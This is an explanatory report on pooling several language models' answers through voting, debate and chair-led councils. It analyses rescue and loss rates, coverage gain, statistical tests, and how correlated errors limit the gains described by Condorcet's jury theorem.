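# Error correction by consensus among language models: when pooling different models helps and why the gain shrinks as models improve

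## How several language models produce one answer

A language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Every model gets some questions wrong, and one common remedy is to put the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and combine the replies. Each model, or each independent run of one model, is a *member* of the group, and the combined reply is the *group answer*. The group answer sometimes corrects a member's mistake and sometimes replaces a member's correct answer with a wrong one.

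A group is worth using only if the first case is more common than the second. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, early 2026) tested groups of four models on written eye-disease cases and described them as, in part, an "error-correction mechanism with diminishing returns". The better the members were on their own, the less the group added. To understand why, one has to know why members disagree and how a group turns their disagreement into one answer.

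### Why the members disagree

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. At higher temperatures, two runs on the same question can draw different tokens early on, and the rest of each answer then continues from different text.

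In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the remaining variation mainly to changes in how many other people are using the server. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches whose size varies with demand, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can determine which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

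*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response diversity, which comes from running one model repeatedly, from model diversity, which comes from using different models. Three models estimated, among other things, people's weight from photographs. In one illustrated case, the models from Alibaba and OpenAI tended to guess too low and the one from Meta too high, and the median of the estimates was closer to the truth than any single model's. More runs of a model that tended to guess low would mostly have produced more low guesses.

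Such leanings differ because developers train their models on different (though overlapping) collections of text, build networks of different size and design, and then adjust the finished models with further training of their own. A fact that is common in one training collection may be rare in another, and two models may tend to read the same ambiguous question differently. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that these causes explain why their mixed groups did well, though their experiment does not separate one cause from another.

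Combining models from different companies helps, but it does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models and found that two models make more similar errors when they come from the same company, share an underlying architecture or are similar in size. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Some of that correlation comes from forecasting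 itself, since a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong at once. But the paper's other possible explanations (training on much the same public internet, similar fine-tuning and the same basic type of network) would apply to ordinary questions too. Models from different developers err on partly different questions, and pooling can correct only the errors they don't share.

### Four procedures on one question

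Suppose several models are asked how long a train journey took. The train left at 22:40 and arrived at 06:15 the next morning, both in local time, and clocks at the destination are one hour ahead. The right answer is 6 hours 35 minutes. A model that ignores the time difference will get 7 hours 35 minutes, and one that corrects for it in the wrong direction will get 8 hours 35 minutes.

The easiest group to set up contains only one model. In *repeated sampling*, a program asks that model the same question several times, starting fresh each time, with the temperature above 0. The program extracts the final answer from each reply, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common answer. If five runs end in 6:35, 7:35, 6:35, 8:35 and 6:35, it returns 6:35.

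Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced this procedure in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) and named it self-consistency. At the time, models usually wrote out their reasoning by taking the most probable token at every step, which gives one line of reasoning and one answer. They instead sampled many lines of reasoning and chose the most common final answer, which is the *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the final answer of run *i* and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They hypothesised that a hard problem has several sound routes to its one right answer, while faulty routes are less likely to lead to the same answer. In the train example, one run might convert the arrival time to 05:15 before subtracting, another might subtract first and then take off the extra hour, and both would get 6:35.

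They also tried giving more weight to replies the model had given higher probability. After adjusting for length, this did about as well as counting every reply equally, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its replies, right or wrong. With PaLM-540B, a Google model since superseded, voting over 40 replies raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

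In a *vote among different models*, a program asks several models the same question and returns the most common answer. For example, if it asks three models from three developers once each and receives the times 6:35, 7:35 and 6:35, it returns 6:35. Using different models helps when one model makes the same mistake repeatedly. If a model nearly always overlooks time zones, a vote among a hundred of its runs will return 7:35 by a wide margin, but two models that account for time zones can outvote it.

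Either kind of vote needs a rule for ties, which is one reason to prefer an odd number of members. It also needs a way to recognise the same answer in different words, which is easy for "395 minutes" and "6 hours 35 minutes", harder for two names of one disease, and hopeless for two essays. In both kinds, the members never see each other's answers, and from here on *vote* refers only to methods with this property.

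In *discussion*, members see one another's answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form, multi-agent debate. Each member first answers alone. The program then gives each member a new prompt containing the others' answers and reasoning, and asks for an updated answer. This step repeats for a set number of rounds; Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds. If the members still disagree at the end, the majority decides (MIT News, *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models*, 2023).

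Suppose the three members begin with 6:35, 7:35 and 8:35, so a vote would have no winner. In the next round, the member that answered 7:35 receives the question and a worked solution that converts the arrival time, and changes its answer to 6:35. The member that answered 8:35 receives the same solution and also changes to 6:35. But nothing in the prompt marks which solution is correct, so the member that began with 6:35 could just as easily have changed to 7:35.

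How readily the models change their answers depends partly on how the prompt is worded. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable", perhaps because of the training that makes chatbots follow instructions. Prompts that made each model keep more firmly to its own solution led to longer debates and better final answers. The models usually converged on one answer, though the procedure does not guarantee it. Researchers still dispute how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from having several answers to count.

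A *council* adds a review step and a model that writes the final answer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted the code for his "LLM Council" in November 2025. The Language Log post *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his description of a simple web app in which models rank one another's work and a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response. According to VentureBeat, he wrote it over a weekend and warned that he would not support it. A few months later, Misaghi and colleagues adapted the code for their medical councils. They kept the three stages of answering, ranking and writing the final response, but changed the prompts so that members returned a diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps in a fixed format.

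Suppose a council of four models is given the train question. The members first answer separately, and their replies are 6:35, 6:35, 7:35 and 8:35. The program then labels the replies Response A to Response D, removes the models' names and sends all four to every member. Hiding the names is meant to stop members from favouring a well-known model. Each member writes down the strengths and weaknesses of every response, including its own, and ranks the four from best to worst. Finally, one model, the *chair*, receives the question, the four responses and the four reviews, and writes the group answer. If most reviews rank a response with the clock conversion first, the chair has good reason to write 6:35.

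However, no code counts the rankings and makes the chair follow the result. The chair is a language model prompted to use the best parts of highly ranked responses, include points on which the members agree, and settle disagreements in favour of the higher-ranked side. In the medical councils, the chair was also one of the four members, so one of the responses it weighed was its own. A chair can merge answers that a program could not count, such as five-step treatment plans. With four members, this takes nine model calls: four answers, four reviews and one synthesis.

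Some systems combine these procedures. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI (2026)* describes a system for grading spoken exams in which three models score a transcript separately, revise their scores after reading each other's reasoning under labels such as "Peer 1", and pass everything to a chair that sets the grade. In one exam, a grader lowered its score for a student's problem framing after a peer commented that the student had never worked through the project's second-order effects. The system doesn't use ranking, but it would still be hard to tell whether the discussion, the chair or another part had corrected an error.

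### Three things called consensus

Writers on these systems call the outcome of nearly all of them "consensus". Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, complains that papers sometimes leave unclear whether they distinguish consensus from majority voting, and reserves the word for cases where no agent disagrees with the proposed answer. Talebirad and colleagues make a similar distinction, using terms from research on human groups. A "combined decision" pools estimates from members that never communicated, while a "consensus decision" follows interaction. Misaghi and colleagues use "consensus process" even though a chair makes the final decision.

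The difference matters because the same starting answers can lead to different results. Suppose three of four models answer 7:35 and one answers 6:35.

If most of the models wrongly answer 7:35 in a vote without discussion, that answer wins, and the one correct model can't change it. The advantage of voting this way is that no model has copied another, so three matching answers are three separate pieces of evidence, weakened only by what the models share from training.

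If the members talk until they all agree, they could settle on either answer, since the other three might adopt the lone member's reasoning or that member might give way to them. They might also never agree, which is why almost all the systems in Tillmann's review stop after a fixed number of rounds. Some then use a majority vote or a judge. Agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final count doesn't show whether a member was persuaded by an argument or changed its answer merely because it was outnumbered.

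A chair's synthesis reads like the view of a group, but one model writes it, and the members don't have to agree. If three of four members answer 7:35 but the reviews rank the lone 6:35 response first, the chair can give either answer. Its prompt includes instructions to include what the members agree on and to favour what they rank highly, which conflict in this case.

A report that "consensus" corrected a model's mistake may therefore mean that answers were counted, that a model changed its answer, or that answers were edited. For each method, one can ask what corrects an error, how to count the corrections against the new mistakes the group introduces, and why there are fewer corrections to make as the models improve.

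## Counting the answers a group rescues and loses

On 100 questions, a group can score four points higher than one of its members by fixing four of the member's mistakes, or by fixing 20 and making 16 new ones. To tell these cases apart, one marks both on the same questions, then counts those that only the group got right and those that only the member got right. The medical councils of Misaghi and colleagues are a good example because their tables give these counts for every member.

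### One hundred eye cases

Misaghi and colleagues gave 100 short written cases of eye disease (vignettes) to 12 models and to three councils of four. The flagship council contained Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, all of which now have successors. The second contained faster, cheaper models from the same four companies, and the third open-source models from China. The researchers grouped models of similar ability, hoping to attribute any gain to differences in how the members reason rather than to one strong model making up for three weak ones. The members of the flagship council were less evenly matched than this plan assumed, ranging from 84% to 95% correct.

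Each of the 15 systems answered each vignette once, giving 1,500 answers. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked them. It accepted a diagnosis that matched the reference or was a synonym for it, and rejected one that was too broad, such as "uveitis" where the reference was "sarcoid panuveitis". It also judged whether a doctor who followed the answer could harm a patient because of unsafe advice, a missing step or a wrong diagnosis.

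To check these marks, the researchers had a second model, o4-mini, mark everything again. The two judges agreed on 96.7% of the diagnoses, but each passed more than 85% of them, so they would have agreed about 77% of the time even if they had given out passes at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.856 for diagnoses but only 0.599 for harm, where the judges agreed on 82.4% of answers.

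The second judge was also stricter about harm, finding it in 33% of the flagship members' answers, against 22.5% for the first. The council cut the harm rate by 12.5 points according to one judge and 14.25 according to the other, so the absolute harm rates are less reliable than the size of the reduction. Even for diagnoses, the judges disagreed on about 50 of the 1,500 answers, and the flagship council's accuracy gain was 4.25 points according to the first judge and 6 according to the second. All the counts below use the first judge's marks.

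### Rescues and losses in the flagship council

The flagship council has four members and 100 vignettes, so there are 400 pairs of a member's answer and the council's answer.

| | Council right | Council wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member right | 355 | 8 | 363 |
| Member wrong | 25 | 12 | 37 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

The 25 wrong answers that the council corrected are rescues, and the 8 right answers that it got wrong are losses. The *rescue rate* is the share of the members' wrong answers that were rescued, 25/37 or 68%. The *loss rate* is the share of their right answers that were lost, 8/363 or 2.2%. Subtracting losses from rescues gives a net gain of 17 answers in 400, which raises accuracy by 4.25 percentage points, from 90.75% (363/400) for the members to 95% (380/400) for the council.

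The pooled table hides large differences between the members.

| Member | Right alone | Rescued | Lost | Council's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 12 of 16 | 1 of 84 | 11 points |
| Grok 4 | 90 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 5 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 94 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 94 | 1 point |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 95 | 0 points |

Nearly half of the rescues were corrections of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally accurate, but the council changed far more of Gemini 3 Pro's results. The council and GPT-5.2 Pro were both right or both wrong on 99 of 100 vignettes. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, the council fixed four mistakes and introduced four, so the last column shows zero even though eight results changed.

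### Coverage gain

Misaghi and colleagues summarise each table with a figure called ΔCoverage, which this report calls *coverage gain*. They took it from *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used it to compare diagnostic teams of models from several companies with the best single model and the best single-company team. Coverage gain is the share of the member's correct answers that the group also got, minus the share of the group's correct answers that the member also got.

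For the flagship council, the first share is 355/363, or 97.8%, and the second is 355/380, or 93.4%. The coverage gain is the difference, 4.4 points.

Yuan and colleagues describe a positive value as a net expansion of what the single system knows. Some algebra shows that it says less than that. Let *S* be the number of questions the member gets right, *G* the number the group gets right, and *B* the number both get right. Then

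coverage gain = B/S − B/G = (BG − BS)/(SG) = B(G − S)/(SG).

With the flagship numbers, this is 355 × 17/(363 × 380) = 0.044. Because *B*, *S* and *G* are all positive (except in the unusual case where the two systems share no correct answer), the sign depends only on *G* − *S*. Coverage gain is positive when the group is more accurate than the member, negative when it is less accurate and zero when they tie.

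Coverage gains from an easy benchmark and a hard one are not comparable. With *n* questions, the coverage gain equals the gain in accuracy, (G − S)/n, multiplied by Bn/(SG). This second factor is the number of questions both systems got right, divided by the number expected if their correct answers were independent. For the flagship council it is 1.03, which is why 4.25 became 4.4. On hard questions it can be much larger. If a member gets 20 questions out of 100 right, and a group gets the same 20 and ten more, accuracy rises by 10 points but the coverage gain is 33 points.

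The flagship council mostly did well by choosing among diagnoses that its members had already made. GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the four members, missed six vignettes and the council got one of those right, so at most one of the council's 95 correct diagnoses was new to all four. These counts are evidence against the conclusion Misaghi and colleagues draw from their positive values, that deliberation takes a council beyond what any individual member can do.

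Both papers also report the Jaccard index, which is the number of questions both systems get right divided by the number at least one gets right. In the flagship table it is 355/388, or 0.915. Unlike coverage gain, the index shows how much the two sets of correct answers differ. For Gemini 3 Pro the coverage gain is 0. A council that copied Gemini 3 Pro every time would also have a coverage gain of 0, but its Jaccard index would be 1. The actual index is 0.919 because of the eight changed results. The two accuracies and the Jaccard index together determine the whole two-by-two table.

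However, the Jaccard index must be high when both systems are accurate. With 363 and 380 correct answers out of 400, it must fall between 0.86 and 0.96, so 0.915 doesn't indicate unusual agreement. Coverage gain also can't exceed 1 minus the Jaccard index, so a group with a large coverage gain over a member must have a low Jaccard index with it. This pattern follows partly from how the measures are defined, so it can't by itself show that diversity caused the gain.

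The word "coverage" has other meanings in this field. *Pool coverage* is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly, regardless of the group's final answer. In the flagship council it was at least 98%, because Gemini 3 Pro had the right diagnosis in four of the council's five failures. In work on models that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of questions the system answers. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions has 80% coverage even if all 80 answers are wrong.

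### The gain identity

Rescue and loss rates are more useful than coverage gain because they show where a gain comes from. Let *a* be the member's accuracy, *r* the rescue rate and *l* the loss rate. The group keeps a share 1 − l of the member's correct answers, which contributes a(1 − l) to its own accuracy. It fixes a share *r* of the wrong ones, which contributes (1 − a)r. Subtracting the member's accuracy gives

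gain = a(1 − l) + (1 − a)r − a = (1 − a)r − a·l.

For flagship diagnoses, this is 0.0925 × 0.676 − 0.9075 × 0.022. Rescues add 6.25 percentage points and losses subtract 2, for a net gain of 4.25.

The gain is positive only when r/l is greater than a/(1 − a), the member's odds of being right. At 90.75% accuracy those odds are 9.8 to 1, and the council's actual r/l was about 31. If the council had rescued wrong answers at only nine times the rate at which it lost right ones, accuracy would have fallen, because there were so many more right answers to lose.

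The identity also helps explain why the flagship council improved safety more than diagnosis. Its members gave 90 harmful answers in 400, and the council's answer was safe in 57 of those cases, a rescue rate of 63%. The council's answer was harmful in 7 of the 310 cases where the member's answer was safe, a loss rate of 2.3%. The rates for diagnosis were similar, at 68% and 2.2%. Safety still improved by 12.5 points and diagnosis by only 4.25, mainly because the members gave 90 harmful answers but only 37 wrong diagnoses. The judges agreed less on harm, which makes the safety rates less certain, but their disagreement can't account for a difference as large as 90 to 37.

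Other papers use the same split under different names. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) applies it to a single model that revises its own answer. "Confidence" is the share of right answers the model keeps, or 1 − l, and "critique" is the share of wrong ones it fixes, or *r*. A follow-up, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), treats both as constant from one round of revision to the next and derives an upper limit on accuracy. For groups, *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) calls the two rates "recovery" and "drift" and measures them on each member's own answer before and after a discussion. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) uses "recovery" and "breakage" but starts from the majority of the members' first answers rather than each member's own, so the same group can have quite different rescue rates under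 the two definitions.

The identity holds for any two systems marked on the same questions, so it can't explain why a group rescues or loses an answer. Also, *r* and *l* are not fixed properties of a procedure, and all three quantities may change if better members replace the current ones.

Counting rescued and lost answers separately shows when a small net gain hides many changes in both directions. In an experiment on medical exam questions in *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), models revised their answers either after reading another model's full text or after receiving no message. In 720 revisions, the answer was right with the text but wrong without it 86 times, and wrong with the text but right without it 75 times. The net gain was 11 right answers, or 1.5 percentage points. A table of accuracies would show only that gain, although the messages changed the result in 161 cases and made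 it worse in almost half of them.

### What to compare a group with

In their main result, Misaghi and colleagues compare each council with the average of its members. This is the right baseline for someone who would otherwise pick one of the four models at random, but it is a weak test of pooling. A program that always returned Gemini 3 Pro's diagnosis would also have scored 95%, with the same gain of 4.25 points.

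Someone who already knows which model is best will want to compare the group with that model. By this standard the flagship council gained nothing, since it and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 95%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the group, because choosing the top scorer after marking partly selects for luck. Under the second judge, the council scored 94% and the best member was GPT-5.2 Pro with 92%, one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A fairer test would choose the best member on one set of questions and compare it with the group on another.

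Tak and colleagues define the "best member" more strictly, as whichever model had the best answer to that particular problem before the discussion. In logic puzzles given to mixed groups of three models, two of which were gpt-oss-20b, the final average beat the initial average in 60% of runs but beat the best initial answer in only 7%. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since no group can improve on a member that starts with a perfect answer. The best initial answer is also the most that choosing among first answers could achieve, and no user could know in advance which member would give it, so a group can fail to beat it and still be useful.

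A council should also be compared with its chair answering alone, because a strong chair may account for most of the council's accuracy. In the eye-disease study the chair was also a member, so its solo answers are among the four rows for each council, but the results don't identify which member was the chair. This makes it hard to explain why the flagship council agreed so closely with GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro could have been the chair and mostly repeated its own first answers, or another model could have been the chair and followed rankings in which GPT-5.2 Pro usually came first.

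Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran more of these comparisons on one system in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions. Grok 4.6, acting as an outside chair, first organised the three answers into notes and then wrote the final answer from those notes. The members did not rank one another. A separate model marked every answer against a detailed checklist, and the council scored 70.98 points out of 100.

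| What the council is compared with | Score | Council's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 66.0 | +5.0 |
| Best member, Claude Opus 5 | 70.52 | +0.47 (−0.69 to 1.61) |
| Grok 4.6 answering alone | 50.19 | +20.79 (15.12 to 28.88) |
| Grok 4.6 merging the answers in one step | 69.12 | +1.87 (0.33 to 3.48) |
| Best answer to each question, chosen after marking | 72.35 | −1.36 (−2.76 to −0.14) |

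Depending on the row, the council won by a wide margin, won modestly, tied or lost slightly. Its lead of 20.79 points over Grok 4.6 alone shows that Grok wasn't relying only on its own knowledge when it wrote the council's answers. However, Grok's solo answers were less than half as long, which probably lowered its score on a checklist that rewards detail. The second row matters most for someone choosing a system. There, the council beat Claude Opus 5 on 49 questions, lost on 49 and tied on two. It is also doubtful that two steps work better than one, because the single step scored 1.69 points higher on the 68 questions where the provider reported the same version of Grok for both methods.

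Both methods also use more compute than a single model. Wu and colleagues' whole procedure produced about 70,000 tokens per question, almost three times as many as Claude Opus 5 alone. A flagship council in the eye-disease study took nine model calls, while each member it was compared with took one. A fair comparison would give one good model the same amount of compute, for instance by having Gemini 3 Pro answer nine times and then taking a vote, but neither study includes such a test. The eye-disease study also lacks a plain vote among the members' first answers, which would have shown whether the reviews and the chair improved on that vote.

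### How much 100 questions can settle

Questions that a member and a group both get right or both get wrong don't show which of them is better. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), two memory systems for chatbots had the same result on 1,473 of 1,985 questions, and the remaining 512 were "the entire evidence". McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, uses only the rescues and losses. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives its statistic as (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions that only the first system and only the second system got right. When these numbers are small, an exact version works better. It gives the probability that fair coin tosses, one for each disagreement, would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did.

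For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 12 rescues and one loss, that probability is 0.003, so the flagship council's lead is very unlikely to be luck. For Grok 4, with eight rescues and three losses, it is 0.23. The even split for Gemini 3 Pro and the single rescue for GPT-5.2 Pro give no evidence of a difference. In these individual comparisons, only the weakest member, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was clearly worse than the council.

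On 100 vignettes, a council can't pass this test with a lead of less than six points over a single member. Even if every disagreement favours the council, it takes at least six of them to bring the probability below the usual threshold of 0.05, because five coin flips all land the same way about 6% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level takes about (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ² questions, where *v* is the variance of the difference in score on one question. In Miller's example, the variance is 1/9 and the difference is three percentage points, which requires 969 questions. When the difference is small, *v* is roughly the share of questions on which the two systems disagree. In the flagship table that share is 33/400, or 8.25%, so detecting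 a one-point difference would take around 6,500 vignettes. Testing the systems on separate sets of questions would take even more, because they tend to fail on the same questions, and that shared difficulty cancels out only when both are scored on the same set.

The 400 pairs in the pooled table come from only 100 vignettes, so each council answer appears four times, once beside each member. The council was wrong on only five vignettes, and those five account for all 20 entries in the "council wrong" column, including all eight losses. Treating the 400 pairs as independent would give a 95% interval for the gain of about 1.5 to 7.0 points. Misaghi and colleagues allowed for correlated answers and got a wider interval, from 0.45 to 8.05. A simple way to avoid the problem is to average the four members' marks on each vignette, then analyse the 100 differences from the council's marks.

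The usual formulas can be too optimistic even after this correction, because they rely on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave when there are many observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks on which they knew each model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Paired comparisons on small benchmarks had the same problem, and they recommend Bayesian intervals instead.

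When new questions are expensive, as doctors' vignettes are, researchers can reduce some of the noise by running every system several times and averaging the results, which evens out the differences between a model's answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The extra answers do not count as extra questions, however. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

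## How a vote cancels errors, and what shared errors do to it

Voting makes it easiest to explain why a group corrects some wrong answers and discards some right ones, because a program only has to count the answers. Mathematicians have studied votes since the eighteenth century, and their results show why pooling answers can work very well and why it often works much less well with language models.

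### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his theorem, which has three premises. The voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. They all have the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and *p* is above 1/2. They also err independently, so learning that one voter is wrong does not change the probability that another is. Then, as the group grows through odd sizes, which avoid ties, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches 1.

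Take five voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The 10 counts the ways to choose which three voters are right, and the 5 counts the ways to choose which four are right. The vote is right 68.3% of the time, 8.3 percentage points more than a single voter. When a given voter is wrong, the group is still right if at least three of the other four are right, so the rescue rate is 47.5%. When that voter is right, the group is wrong if at most one of the others is right, so the loss rate is 17.9%. With 51 such voters the majority is right 92.6% of the time, and with 101 it is right 97.9% of the time, according to *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001).

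If each voter is right only 40% of the time and nothing else changes, the same sum gives the vote an accuracy of 31.7%. The rescue rate is now 17.9% and the loss rate 47.5%, so the vote is 8.3 points less accurate than one voter. Adding voters makes it worse still, because voting amplifies whichever answer the voters lean towards, even when it is wrong.

Voting can lower a model's accuracy even when its average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of true-or-false questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A vote among five runs raises accuracy to 99.1% on the easier half but lowers it to 16.3% on the harder half. The average falls to 57.7%, even though the runs are independent on each question. With more runs, it would fall toward 50%.

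Philosophers have found the same problem with human juries. Jurors who never speak to each other may still all believe the same lying witness, so their errors coincide across trials. Looking only at trials with a lying witness restores independence, but in those trials the jurors are probably worse than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "fundamental tension between independence and competence". Similarly, the runs of the model with the two halves of questions are independent within the harder half, but usually wrong. Across all the questions, they are right 60% of the time, but their errors correlate at 0.375 because most fall in the harder half.

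### More than two possible answers

With only two options, all wrong votes go to the same answer. Open questions have many possible wrong answers, so the most common answer can be correct even if most voters are wrong. In the earlier example of five voters who are each right 40% of the time, two correct answers are enough to win if no two wrong answers match. At least two voters are right 66.3% of the time, so the vote is right that often, compared with 31.7% if the wrong answers are all the same.

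List and Goodin proved the general result. As the number of independent voters grows, the correct answer becomes almost certain to win as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single answer. The correct answer does not need a probability above 1/2. They also calculated how often it wins outright in groups of realistic size:

| Probability of each answer, correct one first | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
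|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 75.3% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 51.2% | 77.0% | 87.3% |
| 0.35, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 50.6% | 88.3% | 97.4% |

In groups of 51 or 101, voters who are right 35% of the time do better than voters who are right 40% of the time, because their wrong votes are more scattered. The 40% voters, in the second row, choose one particular wrong answer with probability 0.35, so the correct answer often fails to win even with 101 voters. If that probability rose above 0.4, the wrong answer would win more often as the group grew.

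Both patterns can occur on the train question. Slips in subtraction might produce 6:25, 6:45 or 5:35 and rarely match, whereas members that overlook the time difference all answer 7:35. When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, they assumed that faulty reasoning would lead to scattered answers. That is plausible for arithmetic, but less so for multiple-choice questions, where the question writer has usually chosen the few wrong options because they look right.

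### The effective number of voters

The theorem also assumes independent errors, which real models do not have. To see what correlation does, write 1 for each right vote and 0 for each wrong one. A single vote then has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of the *N* members has an error correlation of ρ, the sum of their votes has a variance made up of N variances of size p(1 − p) and N(N − 1) covariances of size ρp(1 − p). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

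Var(share) = [p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Without correlation, the second bracket is 1 and the variance shrinks towards zero as members join. With correlation, the variance is as large as that of a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

effective number of voters = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Five voters whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent voters. This effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here, no matter how many more voters join.

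This number describes how much the vote share varies, but it does not by itself determine how often the majority is right. Suppose five voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.5. If that correlation arises because all five give the same voter's answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 64.1% of the time. If it arises because the voters' accuracy varies from question to question, following a beta distribution that gives the same average accuracy and error correlation, the majority is right only 61.1% of the time. Both results are well below the 68.3% that five independent voters would reach.

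Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the number of effective votes for a real panel. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five of them had almost two, and even an unlimited number of similar models would have no more than 2.6.

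The vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, 4.5 points above the average member but only 0.2 points above the best one. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, and their vote was right about 94% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the real panel's accuracy only to 72.2%. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason before answering increased it to 0.456.

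### The lowest error a large group can reach

The effective number of voters has a ceiling, so one would expect a group's error rate to have a floor. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated this floor for true-or-false questions, under a simple assumption about how errors coincide. Every question has a hidden value *U*, the same for all members, which can stand for how easy the question is. Each member also has its own random value ξⱼ. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and the member's total is

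Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ.

The member answers wrongly when its total falls below a threshold. The threshold must be Φ⁻¹(e) to give every member an error rate of *e*. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

In a very large group the members' own random values average out, and only *U* matters. If √ρ · U is below the threshold, each member is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is wrong. The share of questions on which this happens is

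floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ).

Turkmen and colleagues proved that no method of combining the answers can do better under these assumptions, even if it uses the exact error rates and correlations. For members with an error rate of 10%, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With ρ = 0.55, the floor is Φ(−1.73), or 4.2%, so an unlimited number of members would remove more than half of the errors. With ρ = 0.9, the floor is Φ(−1.35), or 8.8%, so they would remove only about an eighth.

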